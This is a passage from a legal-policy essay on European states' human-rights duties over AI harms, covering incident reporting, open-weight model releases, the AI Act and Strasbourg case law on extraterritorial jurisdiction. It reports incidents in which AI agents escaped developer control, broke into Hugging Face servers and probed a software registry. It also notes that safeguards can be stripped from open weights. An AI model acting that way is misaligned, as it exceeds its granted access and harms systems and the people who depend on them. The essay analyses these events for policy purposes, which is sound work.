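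OpenAI's record shows how much depends on that decision. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report about this. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the Graz wiki incident. A Commission spokesman confirmed that it had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not filed a report.

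A lower threshold for reporting would help, but an EU country may not be free to set one. The AI Act's preamble says that countries may not add their own restrictions on developing AI systems unless the Act allows it, and a developer would probably challenge a French reporting law on this ground. If the Act does not cover internal models, that challenge would be weaker, and France would have more freedom to legislate and less of an excuse before the European Court of Human Rights for doing nothing. The United Kingdom does not have this problem because it is outside the EU.

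Victims can also report incidents. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, larger hospitals and many online services must warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These reports do not depend on a foreign developer's honesty, or on anyone knowing that an AI model caused the incident.

### Notification after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow announced the accident that evening.

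Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If radioactive material from an accident is likely to cross a border and could matter for other states' safety, a state must immediately notify those that may be physically affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must say what happened, when and where, and keep them informed. The duty covers private companies' reactors as well as the state's own. The United States, China and Russia are all parties.

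Governments could write a similar treaty for AI, requiring a state to notify others when a model under development on its territory had escaped its developer's control and might have entered computer systems abroad. Each state could still regulate its own developers as it chose, so the United States might accept such a treaty more readily than a European right to inspect laboratories. The treaty would also cover internal models without anyone having to decide whether they were on the market.

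The Soviet government, which ran Chernobyl, knew about the explosion within hours. Because the American government does not run OpenAI, it would first have to require prompt reports from its companies. Even then, a developer could not report an escape until it noticed one. OpenAI took about a week to connect its models with the break-in, and Hugging Face, like the workers at Forsmark, had detected something without knowing where it came from.

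A warning about an AI attack may also arrive too late to help. After a nuclear accident, people some distance away may have hours or days to go indoors or take iodine. At Hugging Face, the models went from running commands on one part of a system to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An AI treaty would have to cover near misses to prevent much harm. After the incident in early July, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a flaw on 6 July, two days before the models got online again, and it could have warned governments at the same time.

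States also break such promises or deny that they apply. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which French experts traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied an accident. The treaty did not produce an explanation, but Europeans had at least learned from their own instruments that the levels were too low to harm them.

The European Convention on Human Rights probably does not require France to obtain a treaty on AI accidents, since other countries would have to agree. *Ilaşcu* suggests that France may, at most, have to ask for one. It could also ask the US government to pass on warnings, or seek agreements with the developers.

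### Defences that do not depend on the developer

Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. This is encouraging for a European government that can't see into foreign laboratories, because the government can still improve security where an attack would do the most damage. Hospitals, for example, can watch for unusual activity on their networks and keep their most important systems separate.

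The EU has begun to plan for this. Henna Virkkunen presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July, the day before OpenAI's models went online. The European Commission (2026) also points to the Cyber Solidarity Act, which strengthens the EU's ability to detect, prepare for and respond to large attacks.

Few hospitals have security staff as good as a technology company's, and the OpenAI models used previously unknown flaws. The hospital in Lyon might be unable to keep such an attacker out, so its plan for emergency care without computers would matter even more. If the hospital had no such plan, officials could not credibly say after July 2026 that a sudden attack of unknown origin was unforeseeable.

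## What is left of the duty once a model's weights are public?

OpenAI could still shut down the models that broke into Hugging Face, and European regulators could question the company about them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can shut the model down. France must still protect the patient in Lyon, but it has fewer ways to do so, and the most useful are measures taken at the hospital.

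### What release changes

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan as a torrent, which lets people copy files directly from each other's computers. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the model stayed in circulation.

A model's large size does little to stop people from copying its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive.

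The developer can also no longer see how people use the model. The provider of a hosted model can suspend an account that seems to be attacking hospitals and give the police its logs. If criminals run downloaded weights on their own machines, the developer has no logs and no account to suspend. It can publish a safer version, but they can keep using the old one.

Users can also remove safeguards. Most models refuse some dangerous requests because their developers trained them to, but anyone with the weights and some skill can reverse that training fairly cheaply. People also share altered versions that refuse almost nothing.

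Refusal scores can mislead regulators even about unaltered models. Mistral, the French developer, reports that its Large 4 model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on standard lists of harmful prompts, and that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, refused about 94%. But according to The Decoder, when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped with attacks without refusing.

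### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used a safeguard that should be harder to undo. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

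The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could use that instead. Somebody with enough skill and computing power could also train K3.1 Pro on the missing material.

Still, Moonshot measured a danger before release and reduced it, which makes it harder for other developers or their governments to argue that this is impossible. No European authority had to approve the result before the weights became public on 4 November 2026.

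### What a state can still reach at home

A government can start with the sites that host the weights. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so French authorities can send an order there. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can become liable if it knows about illegal material and doesn't remove it promptly. But a model isn't illegal just because it is dangerous, so the authorities would need a legal ground for stopping its distribution. Removing the weights would keep the model away from casual users and from companies that might otherwise build it into products. It would not affect existing copies, sites in other countries or torrents, which Mistral used to publish early models in 2023.

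Cloud companies may be a better target, because running a very large model is much harder than storing it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the compressed version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which most people would have to rent. A state can require cloud companies to check who their customers are and to cut off customers the police have linked to an attack. It can't make them watch everything their customers do, since EU law prohibits a general duty to monitor. Attackers can also rent chips in another country, use a stolen account or choose a smaller model that runs on a desktop computer.

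Businesses that use the model openly are the easiest to regulate. If a company in Warsaw builds a tool on Kimi K3.1 Pro to sort emergency patients, inspectors can visit the company, test the tool and order changes. They can also test the exact weights it uses, which they often can't do with a hosted model. These inspections protect patients from a bad tool, but they don't stop hackers from using the model.

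France can prosecute the hackers if it can find them. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to get the advertiser's identity from the internet provider. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had failed to protect the boy. A state whose police couldn't obtain a cloud company's customer records after a fatal attack might fail in the same way. With a downloaded model, those records and the hospital's logs may be the only evidence. An arrest warrant also achieves little if the attacker lives in a country that won't extradite him.

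The remaining duty concerns the likely targets of attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 24 November). The attackers combine automated hacking tools, originally meant for testing defences, with cheap open models or with hosted models they access through illegal resellers. One of the tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

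The NCSC's findings make it difficult for a government to claim that it can do nothing. The agency said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least for now.

Good practice has limits, though. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A hospital that installed every update on the day it arrived would still have been exposed. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon also thinks that AI helps attackers more than defenders for now. A hospital can't let an automated defence switch off equipment whenever it detects something odd, whereas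 attackers don't care if their tools break something.

### The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models

The AI Act has lighter rules for providers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need an authorised representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

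To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, or that require companies with many users to seek separate permission. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 both have custom licences, so a lawyer would have to check the terms of each.

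The Act is less strict about training data than many open-source advocates are, so a model can qualify for its exemption without meeting the standard definition of open source. That definition requires an account of the training data, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it matters least where the danger is greatest. Large 4 is probably above the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months, or about 5.2 million seconds, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip averaged 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, which is plausible for this hardware, the total is:

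4,000 × 5,200,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is twice the threshold. The estimate is rough, and at half that speed the model would be right at the threshold. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is similarly capable, so neither Mistral nor Moonshot could safely assume that an open licence exempts it.

The duties for systemic-risk models apply whether or not the weights are public, but some are of little use after release. For example, a provider can't report an attack it never hears about. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a provider needs to guard the weights only until it publishes or deletes them. The Commission can still order a recall, and the provider can take down its download page, but copies will remain on other people's computers.

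### When the developer has no presence in the EU

Moonshot has to comply with the AI Act if it makes K3.1 Pro available for download in the EU, and it must appoint a representative there if the model has systemic risk. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine in China. But Moonshot can still sell hosted access and subscriptions after releasing the weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and the Commission can threaten its European sales.

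A laboratory with nothing to sell would be harder to influence. Hugging Face would not become the model's provider merely by hosting it. But under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider. This gives the regulator a company to deal with, but it may also make a small firm in Warsaw answer for a model it did not train and does not fully understand.

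A more worrying gap in the guidelines is that someone can make a published model much more dangerous without taking on any of a provider's duties. A person who alters a model normally becomes its provider only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and stripping out the safeguards takes far less. Supplying the altered model may still be a crime under a 2013 EU directive on cyberattacks if the person designed it mainly for breaking into computers.

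Victims may soon have another option under a new product liability directive, which EU countries must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and lets an injured person claim against an importer or representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable. A patient injured by the Warsaw company's tool could claim under the directive, but the family of a patient who died because hackers ran their own copy of the model probably couldn't.

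### A release from Paris

Mistral put Large 4 online as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026. It planned to publish the weights three weeks later, after tests with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, and they were public by 29 October. During those three weeks, unlike in the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company and the people deciding whether to publish were in Paris. Franzen reports that Mistral had also trained the model in its own European data centres.

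The Commission could have examined the model under the AI Act and, if the findings were serious enough, restricted its release. France had less freedom to impose restrictions of its own, but it could have tested the preview, passed its results to the Commission and asked Mistral to wait.

Mistral describes the early testers only as governments and enterprises, Stanciuc writes. If French officials were among them and had found that the model could disable a hospital, a family in Lyon would have a much stronger complaint than it would about Kimi. The decision to publish and the death would both have taken place in France, as the dumping and the explosion had both taken place in Istanbul. (What France owes to people abroad is a separate and harder question.)

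France would answer that the attackers could have used another model. Large 4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, another open model, both scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76%. Switzerland could not rely on this kind of argument in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but every tonne of emissions makes warming slightly worse, whereas a second model of the same ability gives an attacker very little that he didn't already have.

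France's argument is therefore better than Switzerland's was, as long as the French model is no more dangerous than the others. The argument would weaken each time Mistral's models became more capable than the others, and Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model for coding.

### What openness is good for

A rule against publishing weights would disadvantage some people who can now build or use models without asking a large AI company for permission. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants without a signal, and a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model along with its training data.

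The hospital in Lyon might benefit too. It could run an open model on its own computers, so that patients' records never left the building and no foreign company or government could switch the model off. Its security staff could also use the model to look for weaknesses in its systems. Mistral argues that hosted models sometimes refuse this work because their safety systems mistake it for an attack.

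After a wave of serious software flaws in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were probably going into fixing the internet. This is only his best guess, but a count of attacks alone would not show such an increase.

These benefits matter in law because the Court lets states weigh competing interests. A ban on publishing weights could also interfere with freedom of expression. Kimi K3.1 Pro's capabilities are no reason to restrict the cassava model. The case for restricting publication applies only to the few models that would make attackers noticeably more dangerous.

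### Is a published model like a natural hazard?

No government can recall a model once its weights are public. On one view, a state should therefore treat the model as it would a natural hazard such as a mudslide, and concentrate on protecting people where the harm would occur. The Court's cases on natural disasters partly support this view.

*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that hit the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000. The Court said states need even more latitude in dealing with weather, which is beyond human control, than with dangerous human activities. *M. Özel and Others v. Turkey* (2015) concerned the collapse of buildings in an earthquake. The Court explained that a state can't control such events but must take steps to limit their effects, for example through planning and building rules.

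A state can still be held liable under this comparison, as Russia was in *Budayeva*. A mudslide had badly damaged the town's protective dam the year before the disaster, and a state institute had asked for repairs and lookout posts. The authorities provided neither, and the residents had no proper warning. A government that knows hospital security is weak and does nothing about it would be making much the same mistake.

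The comparison describes the copies fairly well for a government that had no part in making or publishing the model, but it is much less convincing for the rest of the problem. Police can arrest an attacker, and regulators can deal with the next release. Attackers also adapt, so a hospital's defences, unlike a dam, need constant work.

The Court also considers how people contributed to a disaster. In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), a water company released water from a reservoir near Vladivostok during exceptionally heavy rain and flooded homes downstream. The authorities had neglected the river channel and let people live in the flood zone. The Court treated the reservoir as a man-made danger and did not accept the rain as an excuse. By the same logic, France could call the release of a Chinese model an outside event, but would find that much harder to argue about a release by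 Mistral, a French company.

### Acting before the weights are public

On another view, a state that can see a release coming must act before it happens. Developers often announce their plans. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still due for release, so the British and American governments knew the release was planned. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately weak, and the testers had given the model a way in.

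A government can also look further ahead, because open models tend to catch up with closed ones after a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting back from the day each open model's weights became public to the market release of the first closed model with an equal or better score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind on release |
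|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap grows until the next open release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on this index, was 93 days behind. The gap may be longer in hacking. Before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Barry compared the best open model then available with earlier closed ones in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Developers may also have had equally strong internal models before the closed ones went on sale, but a government's warning time usually starts when it can test a model or read about it.

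If a closed model can break into hospital computer systems, a European government should expect a downloadable model with similar abilities within about two to seven months. It can't stop a foreign developer such as Moonshot from publishing the weights, but it can ask for a delay, or for early access so that its own experts can look for weaknesses. It can also check whether its hospitals are ready for such attacks.

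The weak point of this view is that foreseeing harm in general terms doesn't tell officials what to do. They can't treat every release as an emergency, and the Court would leave them a good deal of choice between precautions. Warnings from a state's own experts are harder to ignore. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents on 3 November, the day before the K3.1 Pro weights appeared. The British government could not easily claim afterwards that such attacks were a surprise.

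The two views are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose criminals had used an altered copy of K3.1 Pro against the Lyon hospital on 20 November. By then France could do almost nothing about the model, and the Court should not expect France to have recalled the copies. But a closed model had reached the same general level of capability around 1 September, eleven weeks before the attack. That is too little time to replace a hospital's old equipment, but enough to install the available security fixes and rehearse emergency care without computers. The family could fairly ask why nobody had made sure the hospital did so.

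## When does the Court extend a state's duties to people outside its territory?

Unlike a family in Lyon whose relative died on French soil, a family in São Paulo whose relative died because of a French AI model would have to rely on an exception to the territorial rule. The European Court of Human Rights has developed these exceptions since the 1990s, mostly in cases about invasions, arrests and killings, and it has not always been consistent.

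### Control over land and control over people

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995) that a state must secure Convention rights in foreign territory if military action, lawful or not, has given it *effective control over an area*. Turkey had invaded northern Cyprus in 1974, and its troops then kept Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, away from her property there. In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), the Court held Turkey responsible for the local administration as well as its own soldiers, because that administration survived through Turkish military and other support. The Court's factsheet *Extra-territorial jurisdiction of States Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2018) covers both cases.

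A state with effective control over an area outside its territory owes the people there every Convention right. To decide whether a state has such control, the Court looks mainly at how many soldiers the state has there and how much influence its military, economic and political support gives it over the local authorities. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 1, the Court has never found effective control over an area outside the member states of the Council of Europe.

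Under *state agent authority and control*, a state can have jurisdiction over a person anywhere if its agents have power over that person. In February 1999 Kenyan officials at Nairobi airport handed Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to Turkish agents, who flew him to Turkey. In *Öcalan v. Turkey* (2005) the Court held that he had been within Turkey's jurisdiction from the moment of the handover, although Turkey controlled no part of Kenya.

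### The bombing of Belgrade

On 23 April 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian radio and television building in Belgrade, killing sixteen people. A survivor and relatives of some of the dead brought a case against seventeen European members of NATO. None of these states had occupied Belgrade or arrested anyone there, so the applicants argued that a state has jurisdiction over anyone its actions harm, wherever the harm occurs.

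In *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001), the Court rejected the argument that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad simply because it harms them. It reasoned that the words "within their jurisdiction" would then add nothing to Article 1. The Court also regarded the Convention as an essentially regional treaty that did not apply throughout the world, and Yugoslavia was not a party to it. In a later case, the Court explained that Article 1 does not allow a "cause and effect" idea of jurisdiction.

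*Banković* is a serious obstacle for the family in São Paulo, whose complaint is also about cause and effect. A company in France made something that killed a person in Brazil. The NATO states in *Banković* were more directly involved, because they dropped the bomb themselves.

The Court has not applied this reasoning to every cross-border attack. In *Andreou v. Turkey* (2008), Turkish or Turkish Cypriot soldiers fired at a crowd in the United Nations buffer zone in Cyprus and injured a woman standing outside the zone, on land that Turkey did not control. The Court held that she was within Turkey's jurisdiction. The obvious differences from the Belgrade bombing are that Cyprus is a Convention state and that the soldiers were close to the people they shot. Neither fully explains why jurisdiction should cover the shooting but not the bombing.

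### Basra, and owing only some rights

In 2003 the United Kingdom became an occupying power in Iraq and took charge of security in the south-east. *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died in Basra that year. British soldiers shot three of them. A fourth died in an exchange of fire between a British patrol and unidentified gunmen, and a fifth drowned after soldiers forced him into a river. The sixth died in a British military base with 93 wounds on his body. Their relatives complained that Britain had not investigated the deaths properly.

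The Court set out both exceptions and found that all six people had been within British jurisdiction. Britain had taken over some of the powers of an Iraqi government, and its soldiers had exercised authority and control over people who died during security operations. The Court did not decide whether Britain had effective control over south-east Iraq, but acknowledged in a later case that some of the evidence suggested Britain did not.

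*Al-Skeini* also abandoned part of *Banković*. In 2001 the Court had thought that a state owed a person either all the Convention rights or none. In *Al-Skeini* it held that rights could be "divided and tailored" to the situation. For example, soldiers holding a prisoner abroad must not torture him, but their government doesn't have to organise elections in his country.

In an AI case, France could therefore no longer win just by saying that it cannot guarantee fair trials and free elections in Brazil, because the family would be asking only for protection of life. But the family would still have to establish a jurisdictional link, because tailoring only determines what a state owes someone once that link exists.

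The Court took a similar approach in *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), about a man shot at a checkpoint in Iraq. It found that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over people passing through the checkpoint, although it was not an occupying power. The Netherlands had accepted responsibility for security in part of the south-east, and its personnel commanded the checkpoint.

### Shelling in Georgia, poison in London

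In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, held that Russia had no jurisdiction over the people it bombed and shelled during its five-day war with Georgia in August 2008. The judges reasoned that nobody controls an area while two armies are fighting over it "in a context of chaos", and that the same chaos ruled out control over individuals.

The judges also noted that states fighting abroad had not formally suspended any Convention rights, as the treaty allows in wartime, which suggested that those states did not think it applied. They cited the large number of victims and disputed incidents, the volume of evidence, and the separate body of law that already governed warfare. They said that states should give the Court a legal basis for judging such fighting if they wanted it to do so. These practical difficulties are real but have little to do with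 how much power Russia had over the people it was shelling.

The Court still found that Russia had jurisdiction over people it detained during the war and over the areas it occupied afterwards. It also said that isolated acts against people close by, unlike shelling, could create jurisdiction.

That distinction mattered eight months later in *Carter v. Russia* (2021). In 2006, two Russians in London fatally poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer turned dissident, with radioactive polonium-210. A British public inquiry found that they were acting on the instructions of Russia's security service. Although they had not arrested him and Russia controlled no part of London, the Court held that the two agents had physical control over his life. It stressed that the killing was planned, that he was the intended victim, and that it involved "proximate targeting".

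The two 2021 rulings protected Litvinenko, whom agents had singled out for poisoning, but not a family whose street an army was shelling. That distinction was hard to defend as one based on power over people, because the family had no more chance of escape than he did.

### What changed in July 2025

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought the same issue before the Court again. According to *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025), France and the United Kingdom wanted to limit jurisdiction to territory that a state controls and people in its custody, while Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Spain argued that the planned use of firepower across a border is itself a form of control over people.

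On 9 July 2025, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* that people affected by Russia's military attacks in Ukraine had been within Russian jurisdiction from 2014 until Russia left the Convention in September 2022. This included people in areas Russia never controlled.

The judges left *Georgia v. Russia (II)* in place, explaining that it had depended on the chaos of that particular war. They considered the attacks on Ukraine different because Russia had prepared them over a long period, run them as part of a single strategy and used them to take land from Ukraine. By doing so, Russia had "assumed a degree of responsibility" for the people the attacks affected.

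The Court relied on *Al-Skeini* and *Jaloud* for this idea, but they support it only weakly. British and Dutch troops in Iraq had accepted the job of keeping people safe, whereas Russia was firing missiles at people in Ukraine. The scale of the war also seems to have influenced the Court. It called the invasion a watershed in the history of the Convention and said that it had to "reflect anew" on its role in keeping the peace in Europe.

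Khachatryan thought the judgment had closed the loophole for military attacks, but the loophole remained for the war in Georgia. Stan Storimans, a Dutch photojournalist, died on 12 August 2008 when a missile hit the town of Gori. A Dutch inquiry concluded that it was a Russian Iskander carrying cluster munitions. His family argued that the Court should look at the facts of this strike, and the Dutch government added that there had been no chaos at either the launch site or the impact site.

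Three months after the Ukraine judgment, seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected that argument in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025). They said that the July ruling concerned a different war and that the earlier findings about Georgia still applied. They also found that Russia did have jurisdiction for the separate duty to investigate the death, and that it had violated this duty by doing almost nothing. The Court awarded the family 10,000 euros.

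The Court also continues to protect people held by soldiers. In *V.T. and Others v. Azerbaijan* (June 2026), it ruled on the torture and killing of a wounded serviceman. SUD.UA's *The state is responsible for the actions of its servicemen* (2026) reports that Azerbaijan was held responsible for what its soldiers did even though it lacked effective control over the area.

The July judgment therefore widened jurisdiction a good deal, but only for organised military attacks that a state's own forces, or forces it runs, carry out to take control of territory. A software company's release of a model would be very hard to fit into that description.

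### When a state investigates a death abroad

A state can also have a duty to investigate a killing outside its territory even if it had no duty to prevent it. In 2005 gunmen murdered three members of a Turkish Cypriot family in the part of Cyprus that the Cypriot government controls, and the suspects fled to the north. In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019) the Court found that the complaint about Turkey's allegedly inadequate investigation fell within Turkey's jurisdiction. The authorities in the north had opened their own investigation, which created a link between Turkey and the victims' relatives.

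The Court also pointed to *special features*, meaning facts of a particular case that can create a link even if no investigation has begun. Here, the features were Turkey's control of northern Cyprus and the suspects' presence there, which prevented Cyprus from prosecuting them. The Court refuses to define special features in advance, so lawyers can propose new ones but can't be sure which will succeed.

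*Hanan v. Germany* (2021) shows the limits of this approach. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had hijacked. The strike killed civilians, including Abdul Hanan's two sons. German prosecutors investigated the colonel and closed the case. The Court held that opening an investigation was not enough by itself to create jurisdiction, because such a rule might discourage states from investigating deaths in military operations abroad.

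The Court still found a link because of three special features. International law required Germany to investigate a possible war crime by its own soldiers, German law also required this, and an agreement prevented Afghanistan from prosecuting the soldiers. The link made Germany answerable to the Court only for the investigation, which the Court found adequate, and not for the airstrike itself.

### When someone abroad goes to court

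Some relatives of people killed in the Belgrade bombing also sued the Italian government in Italy, where the courts held that they could not hear the claim. In *Marković and Others v. Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights decided that the lawsuit had created a jurisdictional link, so Italy owed the relatives a fair hearing under Article 6 even though the bombing had happened in Belgrade. The relatives still lost, because Article 6 does not require national law to provide a claim.

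*Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025) is closer to an AI case in one respect, because the harm came from a private organisation's rules. The rules barred Caster Semenya, a South African runner, from some women's events unless she lowered her natural testosterone level. She lost challenges to them before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which has its seat in Switzerland, and then before the Swiss Federal Supreme Court.

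In Semenya v. Switzerland, the Grand Chamber held that Caster Semenya's appeal to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court gave her a right to a fair hearing there, which she had not received. It also held that she was outside Switzerland's jurisdiction for her complaints about privacy and discrimination, because nothing else connected her or the athletics rules she challenged with Switzerland. A São Paulo family that sued a French developer in Paris could probably use Article 6 in the same limited way, to claim a fair hearing in the French courts.

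### Nationality and requests for help

After the defeat of Islamic State, Kurdish forces in Syria held French women and their children in camps. The women's parents asked France to bring their daughters and grandchildren home, and France refused. In *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022), the Court reached different conclusions on jurisdiction for two complaints about this refusal.

The Court found that France had no jurisdiction over the complaint about ill-treatment in the camps. The women's French nationality was not enough to establish it, and neither was France's refusal, which had left them there. But the Court found that special features did establish jurisdiction over the complaint about the right of citizens to enter their own country. The families had made repeated official requests, the women and children faced an immediate threat to their lives, they could not leave without French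 help, and the Kurdish authorities were willing to hand them over. France therefore had to deal with the requests without acting arbitrarily, though it didn't have to bring anyone home.

The right to enter one's own country would mean very little if it applied only to people already at the border. The right to life is different because it still protects many people when it applies only within a state's territory. Even a French citizen who died in São Paulo because of an AI model built in France would not come within France's jurisdiction through her nationality alone.

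The Court was stricter with people who had no connection to the state they asked for help. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), four Syrians had applied for visas at the Belgian embassy in Beirut so that they could seek asylum in Belgium. Officials in Brussels refused. The Court held that a decision's effect on someone abroad does not bring that person within a state's jurisdiction. The Syrians had chosen to approach Belgium, and its diplomats had never had control over them. If a visa application were enough to establish jurisdiction, anyone in the world could acquire Convention rights by applying.

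*M.N.* is a bad precedent for the family in São Paulo. Belgium had at least made an individual decision about the Syrians, whereas French officials deciding whether to restrict an AI model will probably never have heard of the person who later dies.

### Influence from a distance

Italy has given money, equipment and training to Libya's coastguard, partly to stop migrants reaching Europe. In *S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025), a boat carrying migrants was sinking off the Libyan coast. The rescue centre in Rome received the distress signal, informed its counterpart in Libya and asked nearby ships to help. A Libyan vessel arrived first and took control of the rescue. It took some survivors back to Libya, while others reached Italy on a Dutch ship.

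The survivors argued that Italy had endangered them by letting the Libyan vessel take part. The Court held that they were not within Italian jurisdiction because officials in Rome did not control the Libyan crew, and Italy's support did not make Libya dependent enough to give Italy control over that stretch of sea. It also held that starting a rescue did not create jurisdiction, since states might otherwise hesitate to help people in distress.

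A government can have much more influence over an AI developer than Italy had over Libya. France can inspect, fine and prosecute a company in Paris, whereas Italy could not give orders to the Libyan coastguard. But France's power over the company does not give it power over the people abroad whom the company's model harms. *S.S.* suggests that subsidising the developer would not give France that power either.

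### When data crosses a border

*Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023) seems more helpful to people abroad. Two researchers, one living in the United States and the other in Germany, complained that British intelligence agencies might have intercepted their communications. The government argued that any interference with their privacy must have happened where the researchers were. The Court held that the interference took place in Britain, because British agencies would have searched, examined and used the messages there, and that it therefore came within Britain's ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

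*A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024) concerned EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 66,000 handsets in 122 countries. French investigators hacked the network from a server in France, collected data from the phones and passed some of it to Britain. Two users in Britain complained, and France objected that it had no jurisdiction over them. The Court rejected the objection because the French authorities had carried out the operation from French territory. (The complaints failed anyway, since the men had not first used the remedies available in France.)

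A lawyer for the São Paulo family would want to apply this reasoning to the right to life. The developer and the officials who failed to regulate it are in Paris, so perhaps the violation took place there too. If so, the family would not need an exception.

The argument's obvious weakness is that a person's messages can be in a different country from her, but her life cannot. Someone can violate the privacy of a writer in Florida by reading her message in Britain. In *M.N.*, Belgian officials had also made their decision in Brussels, and that did not bring the Syrians within Belgium's jurisdiction. Where officials are located is therefore decisive only if they hold something belonging to the person, such as her messages.

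### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

In both data cases, state agents did something to the applicants' communications. State agents also acted in *Öcalan*, where they seized a man, and in *Carter*, where they poisoned one. A family that complains about weak AI rules is instead complaining about an *omission*, a failure to act. No French official attacked the hospital in São Paulo or asked anyone else to do it.

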